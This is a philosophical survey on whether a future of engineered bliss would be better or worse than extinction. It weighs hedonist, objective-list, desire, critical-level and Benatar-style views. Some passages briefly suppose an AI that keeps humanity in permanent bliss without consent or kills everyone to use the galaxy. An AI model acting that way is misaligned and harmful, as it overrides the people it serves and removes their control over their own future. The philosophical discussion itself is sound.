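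Yudkowsky thinks art and knowledge have no value if nobody experiences them. A screensaver that produced beautiful pictures nobody would ever see would be worth nothing to him. He thinks a scientific discovery has its full value only when someone really makes it and takes joy in it, whereas Stock's pill supplies only the joy. He also cares whether people reached their happiness through their own efforts, so he would think less of a future in which a hidden puppet master had arranged it for them.

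One commenter on the essay thought Yudkowsky had stopped asking for reasons too soon. If he values discovery for itself and other people don't, the commenter suggested, the likely explanation is that valuing it makes him happy. But the commenter also allowed that "happiness" might be a conventional name for whatever reason comes last. Yudkowsky could then accept the word and still refuse the pill, because what he calls happiness would include making real discoveries.

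His claim that "full value" needs both parts leaves open how much value joy has without discovery. It might have half the full value, a hundredth of it, or none.

### Losing one value

He takes a more extreme position in *Value is Fragile*, arguing that a future not shaped by a detailed inheritance from human morality would contain "almost nothing of worth". He imagines a mind that has almost every human value except boredom, meaning the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time. He then imagines a mind that seeks the feelings people most enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. This second mind feels that it has made an important discovery, met the perfect lover and helped a friend, though it has done none of these things. Both minds would live in something very like a bliss future. He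 also imagines the opposite case, an agent that makes real discoveries but is not conscious and so cannot enjoy them. He concludes that "a single blow and all value shatters", although he does not think that every possible loss would have this effect.

Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that every intelligent system would eventually tire of repetition. An agent that doesn't know which of its options is best has reason to try several, but once it has searched enough, it does better by sticking with the best one it has found. He regards the human desire for novelty for its own sake as a peculiarity of how people evolved. But he includes it in a short list in *In Praise of Boredom*, along with sympathy and consciousness, and says that losing any one of the three would mean losing most of the future's expected value.

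These claims differ in strength. A future that has lost most of its value could still score 0.4 on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. A future with almost nothing of worth might score 0.001. *Value is Fragile* also describes the future as becoming "null", which would make it no better than extinction. Yudkowsky's examples do not settle which of these is right. They depend on the reader finding the replayed experience dull, but the mind having it is not bored, because he has removed its capacity for boredom. A hedonist can reply that readers are imagining how they would feel if they had to watch. Answering the hedonist requires explaining how a life can lack something important when the person living it is perfectly satisfied.

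### Sisyphus gets what he wants

In Greek myth, the gods condemned Sisyphus to push a stone up a hill for ever, and it rolled back down each time it reached the top. The American philosopher Richard Taylor (1967), in *The Meaning of Life*, took this as a perfect picture of a meaningless existence because nothing ever comes of the work. The pain and effort don't explain the meaninglessness, since the task would be just as pointless if the stone were a pebble.

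Taylor then imagined two changes to the story. In the first, the stones stay at the top and become part of a beautiful and lasting temple, so the work has a point. In the second, the gods take pity on Sisyphus and put a substance in his veins that makes him want only to roll stones. He still achieves nothing, but he gets exactly what he wants, for ever, and feels as though he has been let into heaven.

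Taylor at first says that the substance adds no meaning, because the stones roll back just as before, but he later changes his mind. If Sisyphus hated the work but finished the temple, he would have nothing left to do for eternity except look at it, which Taylor calls a picture of "infinite boredom". Besides, everything real people build, from houses to civilisations, eventually falls into ruin, and their descendants start again. The work of building gave the builders' lives meaning because they wanted to do it. Taylor therefore concludes that the strange meaning Sisyphus gets from his implanted desire was "perhaps just what we were seeking".

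If this is right, a machine that rewired people to love some pointless activity would not deprive them of any meaning that human lives have now. The implications are less clear for people who lie still and feel pleasure. Taylor thought eternal inactivity would be hell because it would be boring, but engineers could prevent the boredom.

Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, accepts that the transformed Sisyphus is fulfilled but denies that this makes his life meaningful. She thinks meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", which requires a person to love something worth loving and engage with it actively. Most people would think something was missing from the life of a man who spent it copying *War and Peace* by hand, however much he enjoyed it. Sisyphus's life would still not be meaningful if his rolling stone happened to scare away vultures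 that would have attacked a nearby village, without his knowing or caring.

Wolf can think of only two ways in which someone could find it fulfilling to roll stones for ever. Either the drug deludes Sisyphus into seeing something in the activity that isn't there, or it reduces his intelligence so that he no longer notices its futility or imagines anything better. In both cases he is worse off in at least one respect, even if he feels much better. This answers the hedonist's point about boredom by identifying a loss that Sisyphus would not notice. It will persuade only those who think that delusion or a loss of intelligence is bad for someone it doesn't hurt.

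Wolf's argument applies most directly to people whom engineers have given a feeling of purpose. She distinguishes fulfilment from pleasures such as lying on a beach or eating a ripe peach, because being fulfilled by something partly means seeing it as worthwhile. Someone under raw stimulation may feel pleasure without seeing anything as worthwhile. They would then have neither fulfilment nor meaning, though they would not be deluded.

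Their pleasure can still have value. Wolf treats meaning as a third kind of value alongside happiness and morality, so a life without meaning can still contain a great deal of happiness. She does not claim that the drug leaves Sisyphus worse off overall. People who agree with Mill that it is better to be a dissatisfied human being than a satisfied pig may think that it does, while others may think that he might as well enjoy a task he cannot escape. She says both groups may agree that it is "better still not to be Sisyphus at all". In context, this means that a different life would be better, not that having no life would be.

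Taylor and Wolf mainly disagree about whether some activities are worth doing even if nobody wants to do them. Wolf offers no full theory of which activities these are, but she does not need achievements to last for ever, as Taylor's temple must. Looking after a frail parent can give meaning to a life, even though the parent will die and in time nobody will remember the care.

### From missing goods to a low score

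If knowledge, friendship and real achievement matter, the value of a bliss future depends on how these goods combine with pleasure. If each adds its own value independently, a future with perfect happiness and nothing else still has all the value that happiness can contribute. It is worth far less if each good has little value without the others.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest the second possibility. They list mistakes that a rich and peaceful civilisation could make without anyone in it feeling discontented, and one is a future of blissful "happiness machines". Another is filling the universe with identical lives, each perfected in isolation, which would lose almost everything of value if variety matters. They think one such flaw might ruin an otherwise excellent future, and they offer a simple model of how this could happen.

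In the model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, which could include happiness, autonomy and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its average is ½. With *n* factors,

V = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ

and, because the factors are independent, the expected value of V is the product of their averages, (½)ⁿ. For five factors this is

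½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/32, or about 0.03.

The typical future scores even lower than this, because a few very good futures raise the average. The median score is about 0.009, the 75th percentile is 0.034, and even the 99.9th percentile is only about 0.48.

For engineered bliss, one of the model's five factors is happiness, which is set to 1. The table compares the product of the factors with their simple average, which treats the goods as separate and equally important.

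| Score on each of the other four factors | Average of all five | Product of all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0625 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

If each of the other goods is at 0.1, the bliss future has more than a quarter of the best future's value when the values of the goods are added, but only one ten-thousandth when they are multiplied. If the other goods are at 0, multiplying makes the bliss future exactly as bad as extinction. Extra pleasure cannot compensate because happiness is already at its maximum.

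Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a toy model and support it mostly by analogy. They compare it to personal wealth, which behaves roughly like a product of many causes. They also suggest that someone who has everything else but lives with chronic pain or severe depression may be closer in well-being to an average person than to someone who has everything. The second analogy is a weak one for bliss, because pain and depression feel terrible and make it harder to enjoy anything else, while a lack of knowledge has neither effect on someone in engineered bliss. A person could accept the chronic pain example and still think that pleasure keeps most of its value when it is the only good left.

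### Catastrophe without extinction

Researchers who study threats to humanity's future often put extinction in the same category as outcomes that people survive. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves explains that a definition limited to extinction would leave out other outcomes that "would be similarly bad". Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines the category by the loss of humanity's potential and includes an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he calls extinction only the most striking way humanity could lose everything it might have achieved. Bostrom's term "flawed realisation" covers cases in which humanity develops all the technology it ever will but uses it in a way that is dismally and permanently flawed. If the objective list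 theorist is right that wireheads' lives are worth little, a world of wireheads looked after by superb machines would fit that description well.

In *Losing the Future*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine galaxies full of the smallest possible brains that can feel pleasure, all feeling as much of it as they can for ever. They call this "an incomprehensible tragedy", but only relative to the more varied and complex happy future that could have existed instead. They put the chance that a superintelligent AI would care about happy experiences at well below 50 per cent, and they think a universe with no one to enjoy it is more likely.

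A future can be a tragedy in this sense and still be better than nothing. If a bliss future kept only a thousandth of the value humanity could have had, it would make sense to class it with extinction and try hard to avoid both. But if those were the only two outcomes left, the difference between them would be that thousandth, which could be enormous. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Very few people would conclude that such a society was hardly worth having.

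Some writers on AI risk sort futures into broad bins by value. A "Strong Utopia" achieves at least 95 per cent of the future's potential value, while a "Weak Utopia" achieves less but is still glorious by present standards. The next bin, "Pretty Good", is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022. "Conscious Meh" contains a great deal of conscious experience and is worse than "Pretty Good" but no worse than an empty universe. "Unconscious Meh" covers the same range of value with little or no consciousness. Only the two lowest bins, "Weak Dystopia" and "Strong Dystopia", are worse than an empty universe.

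If bliss alone is a very minor good, a bliss future belongs in "Conscious Meh". The word "dystopia" is confusing here because Ord uses it for a world that may have a little value, while *Losing the Future* uses it for futures that keep only a fragment of human values. Neither use implies that extinction would be better.

None of the arguments so far shows that a bliss future would be worse than extinction. Nozick and Wolf describe goods that such a future would lack, but an empty universe lacks them too. In the product model, no factor is negative, so a bliss future cannot score below 0, the value of extinction. To show that bliss is worse, one would have to find something in it bad enough to outweigh the pleasure.

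### Thwarted and engineered desires

For a desire theorist, the verdict on a bliss future depends on which desires count, not on whether achievement is valuable in itself. If the old desires count, life goes very badly for the woman whom a machine rewired before she could finish her book or raise her daughter, even though her new desire is perfectly satisfied. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people might redesign their own and their children's preferences to be highly satisfied with circumstances that are "tragically mediocre" compared with what was possible.

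A theorist who counts only a wireheaded person's present desires still has to decide how to measure their satisfaction. If the measure is the proportion satisfied, she is as well off as anyone can be, because her only desire is always fulfilled. If it is the total, someone who satisfies eighty of a hundred strong desires may be better off than she is. Engineers could then raise her total by strengthening her desire or by giving her a thousand others that are just as easy to satisfy.

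If her earlier desires also count, she has lost a great deal through the change. But this objection is strongest for the first generation. People who wanted nothing but bliss from the start would have no earlier plans to frustrate, and in a future lasting millions of years almost everyone would be like them. A desire theorist could still object on behalf of earlier generations who had hoped for something better from their descendants, but those hopes would have to outweigh the satisfaction of everyone who came later.

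Extinction would frustrate the woman's earlier plans just as completely, since she cannot finish her book if she is dead, and it would leave her with no later desires to satisfy. So on most versions of the theory, she does at least as well in bliss as in death. The exception is someone who wants to avoid permanent bliss even more than she wants to avoid death. If her earlier desires count, a desire theorist has to take that preference seriously.

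### Adding something to the pleasure

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, asks what people would do in a "solved world", where machines can do everything better than they can and human effort serves no practical purpose. According to Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, Bostrom tries to defend wireheading against its bad reputation. He suggests that people find it repellent because the nearest things they know are drugs and pornography. A good version might let someone walk through the woods at sunrise with the joy of a first child's birth and the excitement Einstein felt when he glimpsed relativity. That person would feel intense engineered pleasure while still awake and aware of the real woods around them.

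Bostrom has further suggestions for people who would still consider this cheating. Engineers could give them the taste of a great critic, so that they could spend their lives on great art. If art eventually stopped interesting them, they could turn to quieter pleasures that don't depend on novelty, such as a cup of tea. They could climb Everest on foot even though a machine could put them on the summit. Someone who needed to make a difference to others could climb it for a friend who had pledged to be sad otherwise, though Alexander finds this a little gimmicky. People could also keep religious rituals or honour a grandmother's wish that her descendants remember her, which no robot could do for them.

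Alexander doubts that all of this would work. Sport might lose its excitement if a computer could predict from an athlete's genes and training exactly how much they could lift, and prayer might be difficult for people with no unmet needs.

In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) identifies two parts of the book's reply. The first is that life in the solved world might make up for any lack of meaning with pleasure, beauty and activities that fully engage people's abilities, including "artificial purpose" from challenges that an AI designs for them. The second is that such a life might not lack meaning at all. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value, which people could no longer do if machines did everything better. Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate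 what is good, and asks why this would not be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh pleasure against meaning, so readers cannot tell whether the compensation is sufficient. He adds that Bostrom does not systematically defend his own account of meaning against its rivals.

These proposals show that people might have intense engineered pleasure without giving up everything else, which makes a future with nothing but pleasure look like a needless waste. They do not show that bliss alone is worth more than its critics think, because someone who studies art and climbs mountains is no longer living in a bliss future as defined here.

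The idea of a solved world also affects what bliss should be compared with. Much of the appeal of striving and achievement depends on people's efforts being needed. If machines will make those efforts unnecessary in every good future, even the best feasible future will lack some of what Nozick and Wolf prize, so a bliss future loses less by comparison. Alexander treats safe wireheading as the worst that could happen in a solved world, a fallback if people could find nothing better to do, but this is reassuring only to those who would rather have wireheading than nothing.

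## The view that it would be worse than extinction

A painless future could be worse than extinction if it contained something bad that nobody in it feels, or if it prevented something better. On some views, it could be worse merely because the lives in it were not good enough. Hedonists respond to nearly all of these arguments by asking for whom this future is worse if everyone in it is glad to be there.

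### Bads that nobody feels

Lacking something good is different from having something bad. Suppose a man on his way to buy an ice cream has to turn back because of severe back pain. He misses the pleasure of the ice cream, but the missing pleasure does not account for his pain. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, uses this case to show that some things are bad in themselves, and argues that a theory of what makes lives go well does not automatically tell us what they are. Kauppinen (2022), in *Epistemic Welfare Bads and Other Failures of Reason*, calls the mere absence of a good a privative bad, which adds nothing to a life, and something that counts against a life a robust bad. Only robust bads could make a permanently blissful life worse than no life for the person living it, because the dead also lack whatever goods that life lacks.

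False belief is a better candidate than ignorance for something positively bad for people. Everyone is ignorant of countless truths, and if each one counted against us, no life would be worth living. The philosopher Shelly Kagan, whose *An Introduction to Ill-Being* (2014) uses knowledge as its main illustration, thinks it is positively bad to believe something false when the evidence points the other way. Thomas Hurka has applied a similar idea to Nozick's experience machine. As Mathison reports it, Hurka thinks that false beliefs about one's own surroundings and life are bad, and that their badness is greater than the goodness of the corresponding true beliefs. On this view, someone floating in a tank who is sure he has just won the World Series is worse off in one respect than someone with no beliefs at all.

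It is not clear that this is really an evil. People in the machine believe what all their evidence supports, so they avoid the error that Kagan thinks worst. According to Kauppinen, Hurka's later view is that a false belief is robustly bad only if it is also unjustified, so theirs would not be. Rice's *Objective List Theories and Ill-Being* defends an objective list on which false beliefs, unhealthy relationships and failed projects never directly make a life worse, although they can have bad effects or prevent real goods.

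Another difficulty is that emptier bliss contains less deception and failure. Bradford observes in *Failure* that if achievement is good, it is natural to think failure is bad. But people under raw stimulation attempt nothing, so they fail at nothing. Similarly, Kauppinen thinks that children whom a cult leader has raised on a distorted picture of the world are badly off, even if the leader is benevolent and they are happy, because they are likely to settle for false answers to fundamental questions. But someone who isn't using their reason can't fail at using it. The objection from deception and failure therefore applies more to the experience machine, where people still think and strive, than to electrodes.

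Wireheaded people have still lost their autonomy. Mathison imagines a scale of autonomy from 100, for complete self-government, to 0, for complete control by others, and points out that a person's place on it doesn't settle how good or bad that is for them. The value could run from +100 to 0, so that losing all autonomy is only the loss of a good, or from +50 to −50, so that the loss is a robust bad, meaning bad in itself. Suppose constant pleasure adds 40 to a life and nothing counts except pleasure and autonomy. A wireheaded person with no autonomy then scores 40 on the first scale and −10 on the second.

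To test whether losing autonomy is a robust bad, Mathison considers happy people who have hardly any. His examples include the Epsilons, the lowest caste in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, and Truman, the hero of the film *The Truman Show*, whose whole town is the set of a television show. If their lives seemed worse than nothing despite their happiness, that would show that the loss is a robust bad. Mathison thinks their lives are worth living. He has no answer to someone who insists that losing autonomy is mildly bad in itself, but a mild bad would not outweigh a lifetime of the most intense pleasure that engineers can produce.

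An objective list theorist could get a negative total more easily by giving the pleasure less weight. According to the philosopher Richard Kraut, whose theory Mathison discusses at length, enjoyment benefits people only if what they enjoy is part of their flourishing. If the pleasure from the electrodes counts for nothing, even a mild bad makes the total negative.

Desire theorists have their own version of this view. In *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, Heathwood (2022) asks what is bad for people if satisfying their desires is good for them. Mathison's answer is getting something they are averse to, which is more than failing to get what they want. Someone who dreaded the electrodes and then received them would have a robust bad, even if they no longer felt the dread. But this applies only to people who once dreaded the electrodes, and most of them also dreaded death.

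Defenders of this view can answer the hedonist's challenge by saying that the future is worse for the people in it even though they don't know it, like the satisfied but betrayed people in Nozick's example. The hedonist can reply that pain is the one robust bad that hardly anyone disputes. Jason Raibley's *Less than Zero?* (2022) argues that certain states of experience are robust bads that theories of well-being must recognise. A bliss future has no bad experiences, unless the electrodes produce craving without pleasure. The judgement that unfelt bads could outweigh unlimited felt pleasure is much more disputed than the judgement that pain is bad.

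### Dignity and *Brave New World*

Huxley's novel, published in 1932, is also the main text for people who think contentment can be degrading. Its World State breeds people in castes, teaches them in their sleep to like their place, and gives them a drug called soma for any unhappiness that remains. The American bioethicist Leon Kass, in *Brave New Biology* (2002), grants that this society has eliminated disease, war, guilt and grief. But he thinks that doing so has left people with shallow attachments and trivial pursuits, as "creatures of human shape but stunted humanity". Even Reason's *On Human Dignity*, which disputes Kass's fears about biotechnology, agrees that Huxley's characters are degraded.

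Kass does not think consent removes the problem. NYU's *The New Biology*, a summary of one of his earlier essays, lists "voluntary self-degradation and dehumanization" among his concerns and includes technologies of pleasure under it. MercatorNet's *Brave New Biology* argues that people who care only about preserving life, liberty and contentment have no defence against freely making choices that degrade them, and could read Huxley and ask, "Why not?"

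This argument supports preferring ordinary human life to the World State, but preferring an empty planet to the World State requires a further argument, which might compare humanity to a church. Some believers would rather see their church demolished than turned into a nightclub, however much the dancers enjoyed it, because they think its history calls for respect that a nightclub violates and a vacant lot does not. If human beings have a similar dignity, keeping them forever in a debased condition could be an affront to it in a way that their absence would not be.

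The comparison explains the feeling well but is weak as a ranking of futures. Unlike a church, wireheaded people have something to lose if someone ends their lives. Few people who love a contented patient with dementia think her continued existence is an affront to the person she was. The argument also has an odd implication for hedonium. Matter that never had a human shape has not fallen from anything, so on grounds of dignity alone it would be better to kill everyone and make hedonium than to keep people alive in bliss. Huxley contrasts his contented society with a life of poetry, danger and grief, not with a lifeless world. The outsider in the novel hangs himself, but this suggests only that he could not bear to live there, not that the contented citizens would be better off dead.

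### Lives that are good but not good enough

Critical-level views can put a bliss future below zero without finding anything bad in it. On these views, adding a person makes the world better only if that person's well-being over a lifetime is above some level *c*. A life at exactly *c* leaves the value of the world unchanged, and a life below it makes the world worse. In symbols,

V = (*v*₁ − *c*) + (*v*₂ − *c*) + … + (*v*ₙ − *c*)

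If *c* is zero, this is the total view again.

Suppose an objective list theorist gives a wireheaded life a score of 2, because it contains pleasure and nothing else, and sets the critical level at 5. Each life then contributes 2 − 5 = −3. Ten billion such lives give a total of

10,000,000,000 × (2 − 5) = −30,000,000,000

An empty world scores 0, so the bliss future is worse by 30 billion, although nobody in it suffers. It also gets worse the longer it lasts. If a new generation of the same size replaces the old one 10,000 times, the total falls to about minus 300 trillion. A hedonist who accepted the same critical level but scored each life at 100 would get plus 950 billion for the first generation. So a critical level makes the bliss future worse than extinction only for someone who also assigns little value to pleasure.

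Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes two reasons for adopting a positive critical level, neither of which concerns wireheading. First, it blocks the repugnant conclusion, the total view's implication that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. It does so by counting barely good lives as losses. Second, it favours long lives over short ones. With *c* at 3, one life worth 10 contributes 7, whereas two lives half as long and worth 5 each contribute 4 in total.

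The second reason matters a great deal for engineered bliss, because engineers could change how long lives last. If a wireheaded life scores 2 after 80 years and keeps gaining value at the same rate, it reaches 5 after 200 years and 25 after a thousand. Very long lives in bliss would therefore pass the critical level, unless repeated pleasure stops adding value, while very short ones would fall far below it. Mogensen discusses a forecast by the economist Robin Hanson in which copies of human minds do most economic work and many exist for only minutes or hours. A critical-level theorist would have to call this a moral catastrophe even if every copy enjoyed its brief existence. Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that a future of happy but very short-lived beings might have negative value on such a view. Hedonium made of brief flashes of pleasure, with no continuing minds, would be the worst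 case.

Some critical-level theorists would exempt hedonium from a positive critical level. Charles Blackorby and his colleagues set a lower level for creatures whose lives are less unified over time, and suggest zero for those that live only in the present. Hedonium without memory fits that description, so any pleasure in it would count as a gain, while the same amount of pleasure in a human life might count as a loss. Mogensen objects that varying the level this way brings back the repugnant conclusion, since enough barely happy ants would be better than any population of flourishing people.

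A fixed level has its own disturbing results. Mogensen points out that most wild animals probably fall below any level high enough to block the repugnant conclusion, so the world would be better without them even if their lives are good. The view can also favour misery over bliss. A million people in torment, each with a life worth −1,000, would contribute a million times −1,005, or about minus one billion, so by this arithmetic it would be far better to create them than the ten billion happy, wireheaded people.

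Critical-level theorists admit that the future would be worse for nobody, but most hedonists can't reject the view on that ground alone. They think an empty universe is worse than one full of hedonium, even though nobody exists in an empty universe for whom it could be worse. They can argue more narrowly that if a life is good for the person who lives it and harms no one else, it is hard to see how adding it could make the world worse. Critical-level theorists have to deny this, and their best reason is that accepting it leads to the repugnant conclusion, which gives no reason to agree with them to a hedonist who doesn't find that conclusion repugnant.

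### Being kept happy

The political tradition of republicanism holds that people are unfree whenever they live at someone else's mercy, even if the master is kind. By this standard, an AI or a ruler that kept humanity in permanent bliss would dominate everyone completely. Extinction by a natural cause, such as a volcanic eruption, would involve no domination, so a bliss future could contain a grave injustice that this kind of extinction would not.

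The injustice would also continue. An AI that killed everyone would wrong about eight billion people once, but one that bred new people for bliss might wrong every generation it created. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the related possibility that owning a digital being with moral status may be wrong in itself, even if that being enjoys its life and wants to do its work. If each such wrong makes the world worse, a bliss future that lasted long enough could involve more of them than killing everyone would.

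Mathison gives a reason to think that this confuses being wronged with being worse off. He accepts that indoctrinating people is a serious wrong, but denies that it leaves them worse off than losing the same autonomy in some other way, such as through addiction. He thinks much of the repulsion people feel at happy slaves and happy Epsilons is a response to what someone did to them, which people mistake for a judgement about how well those lives are going.

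Removing the ruler from the scenario tests whether people are objecting to domination. Suppose a fungus spreads around the world and leaves everyone in permanent bliss, while machines built long before for hospitals go on feeding them. No one is at anyone's mercy, so people who find this future just as bad as bliss under a ruler were not objecting to domination. Or suppose an AI is about to put everyone in bliss, but an asteroid will kill them all first unless someone deflects it. Someone who could stop only the asteroid, and would do so, does not think that domination makes the bliss worse than extinction, however strongly they condemn the AI.

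A defender of the objection can say that they would let the asteroid strike. They may argue that domination is a relation between people and whoever controls them, so it is a feature of the future itself and not just of the act that began it. This position is consistent, but it implies that it would have been better if generations of people who never had a complaint had not existed, because of who controls the machinery. That puts a great deal of weight on a relation those people would never notice.

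Consent would answer part of the objection, because adults who freely made an informed choice would not be victims in the way that people seized by an AI would be. Consent may also affect the value of the bliss. The philosopher Will Kymlicka argues that a person's life goes better only if they lead it "from the inside", according to their own beliefs about value. On that view, imposed pleasure is worth nothing to someone who rejects it, but chosen pleasure might be worth a lot. Mathison finds this too strong, because a patient still benefits from being well even if the doctor gave the right treatment without asking. Even if Kymlicka is right, the lack of endorsement would make the pleasure worthless, not bad.

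Consent to permanent bliss would have to be genuine. Kauppinen suggests that people's desires are their own only if they come from using their rational capacities, so a machine that bypassed those capacities and installed a wish for bliss would not have obtained consent. The consent would also be irrevocable. John Stuart Mill thought people could not validly sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up for good, and permanent bliss raises a similar worry. Later generations could not consent to how they were made, although no child ever does. Consent would also not answer the other objections. If a wireheaded life scores 2 and the critical level is 5, it contributes −3 whether or not the person chose it.

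### When stopping might be better

Most philosophers who have argued that humanity should end base their case on suffering. Mogensen's survey includes David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if there were no more conscious life, and Todd May, who thinks people should take the case for human extinction seriously because humans torment so many animals. Engineered bliss would remove much of what Benatar objects to, but it would answer May's concern only if it also ended the harm to animals.

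Handfield, in *A good exit*, gives reasons more relevant to a painless future. Humanity will die out eventually, he argues, because the universe will not stay habitable for ever. The alternative to extinction now is therefore extinction later, and what matters is the quality of the lives in between. He assumes that it is better for a population not to exist if everyone in it falls below some sufficiently low threshold of well-being. Handfield has in mind lives of pain and hardship under a dying sun, not lives of pleasure. But he does not say exactly where the threshold lies, and someone who believes in unfelt bads or a positive critical level could put wireheaded lives below it.

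Handfield also considers whether a bad ending spoils what came before. Hurka observes that many people think Muhammad Ali's boxing career would have been better without his last fights, against Larry Holmes and Trevor Berbick. Ali fought well in them by most boxers' standards, but so far below his best that the fights detracted from his career. Handfield writes that if the height of human achievement is what matters, it might be better for humanity to go extinct before mediocrity and degradation become more common. He doesn't find this way of valuing history especially plausible, but says he cannot refute it.

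The example supports a different conclusion about engineered bliss. Ali's admirers wished that he had retired before fighting Holmes, not that he had died. A humanity that gave up science and art for permanent pleasure would be like a retired boxer, since it would produce no inferior work to diminish its earlier achievements.

Handfield's most useful idea is a simple model of how generations benefit one another. The well-being of generation *i*, if there are *n* generations in all, is

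*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*)

where *p*ᵢ stands for the goods that the generation enjoys privately and *s*ᵢ(*n*) for what it gains or loses from later generations' treatment of its projects. The second term can be negative. If our descendants commit terrible injustices or destroy great works of art, Handfield suggests, our own lives may be worse for it, even after we are dead.

Suppose the next generation would enjoy private goods worth 100 in permanent bliss, but would abandon everything the present generation worked for, reducing the present generation's well-being by 10. People now would have a reason of their own to want no successors, even though it would be impartially better for the successors to exist. Handfield describes a similar conflict, in which people dread a future whose practices they find hateful, although those living in it would be well off. The clearest answer to the hedonist's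 challenge is therefore that the future is worse for us. But the example also suggests why preferring extinction might be a mistake, since our loss would have to count for more than all of their happiness.

Handfield thinks such a case is unlikely because values rarely change so sharply between generations, but engineers who could rewire people's brains might change values very quickly. He adds that people with values so alien to ours might not be our cultural descendants, in which case our culture would already have ended. The people in a bliss future would then have no cultural tie to us, and our projects would be lost just as if no one had followed us.

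### Who might come after us

The comparison so far assumes that the world would stay empty after human extinction. But another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere, and do better with the planet than people in permanent bliss would. A bliss civilisation whose machines spread through space could prevent this for ever. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the first period of settlement will claim essentially all the resources that will ever be within reach, so whoever expands first may decide what happens to those resources.

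The argument does not need bliss to be bad in itself. Let *b* be the value of the bliss future, *q* the chance that others would use the same resources if humans were gone, and *A* the average value of what they would do with them. Extinction is then the better prospect if

*qA* > *b*

If bliss is worth only 0.001 of the best feasible future, and successors would on average achieve half the value of the best, extinction is better whenever the chance that successors appear is above one in 500. If bliss is worth 0.2, the chance must be above 40 per cent. The argument has no force for a hedonist who thinks that hedonium is the best possible use of matter, because no successor could do better.

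In discussing how likely successors are, Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁰ Earth-like planets in the observable universe, about a billion of them in the Milky Way. Earth was among the last fifth to form, so species elsewhere have had plenty of time to appear, yet we see no sign of them. One explanation he mentions is that complex, intelligent animals are fairly common but hardly ever develop technology that builds up from one generation to the next. If so, successors on Earth are unlikely too, although complex life here may have about a billion years left to produce one.

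We also can't safely assume that successors would do well. Mogensen says that neither the indifference of nature nor the values of some successor species inspires much confidence. Successors might torture animals, wirehead themselves or fill their region of space with suffering, and if the bad outcomes were serious enough, *A* could be negative. In that case, the universe would be better with a harmless civilisation that kept everyone else out.

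Whether extinction leaves room for successors also depends on its cause. Mogensen notes that an engineered pandemic would probably spare animals only distantly related to us, and successors could evolve from them. But an AI that killed everyone and then used the galaxy for its own purposes would exclude successors as thoroughly as a bliss civilisation would.

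## The view that bliss is no better than nothing

An AI that filled an empty planet with ten billion blissful people would not rescue anybody, because nobody there had been unhappy or waiting to be born. Some philosophers conclude that a future of perfect bliss and an empty world are equally good, or so nearly equal that the slightest flaw in the bliss would make the empty world better. They deny that pleasure, however intense, gives a world any real advantage over an empty one, so they need not claim that blissful lives contain hidden evils or fall below some critical level.

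### Benatar's asymmetry

David Benatar, a philosopher at the University of Cape Town, agrees with hedonists that pleasure is good for whoever feels it, but denies that this makes existing better than never existing. In *Every Conceivable Harm*, he defends an asymmetry between pain and pleasure that he had set out in an earlier book. He compares a world in which someone exists with one in which that person never does.

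| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| **Pain** | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| **Pleasure** | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone. In the right-hand column, "good" means better than the entry on the left, and "not bad" means no worse than it. Never existing is therefore better than existing in the first row and no worse in the second. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm. His critic David Boonin imagined a Lucky Child who would have a million units of pleasure and only a hundred of pain. Benatar replied that coming into existence would harm even this child.

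Now suppose engineers create someone who can feel only pleasure. Because this person has no pain to avoid, never existing loses its only advantage over existing. Existing still has no advantage over never existing, so the two are equally good. The same would be true for ten billion such people or a galaxy of hedonium.

Benatar's main reason for accepting the asymmetry is that it explains four other judgements, which he thinks most people share:

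- We have a duty not to create miserable people, but no duty to create happy ones.
- It is odd to have a child for that child's own sake, but not odd to refrain from having one who would suffer.
- Parents can regret, for a child's sake, having created a child who suffers. They cannot regret, for the sake of someone who never existed, having failed to create a happy one.
- We are rightly sad about suffering in distant places, but we don't mourn the happy people missing from uninhabited planets.

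One objection is that Benatar's table contradicts itself. If calling pleasure good means that it is better than no pleasure, then its absence must be worse. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, attributes this argument to Ben Bradley and reports Benatar's answer that pleasure is better than an absence that deprives somebody. Benatar's position is consistent because he thinks it good that sentient beings have pleasure, but not that there are sentient beings to have it.

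A more serious difficulty is that Benatar judges absent pain by the interests of the person who would have felt it. Someone in permanent bliss would have a very strong interest in their pleasure. If the interests of people who never exist can make absent pain good, it is hard to see why they can't make absent pleasure bad. To defend this difference, Benatar has to rely on his four judgements, and other principles might explain some of them. Elizabeth Harman suggests that we have much weaker reasons to cause good experiences than to prevent suffering. On her account, a bliss future would be somewhat better than nothing. Draper finds this unsatisfying because it does not explain why adding decades of happiness to an existing life matters so much more than creating someone who will have them.

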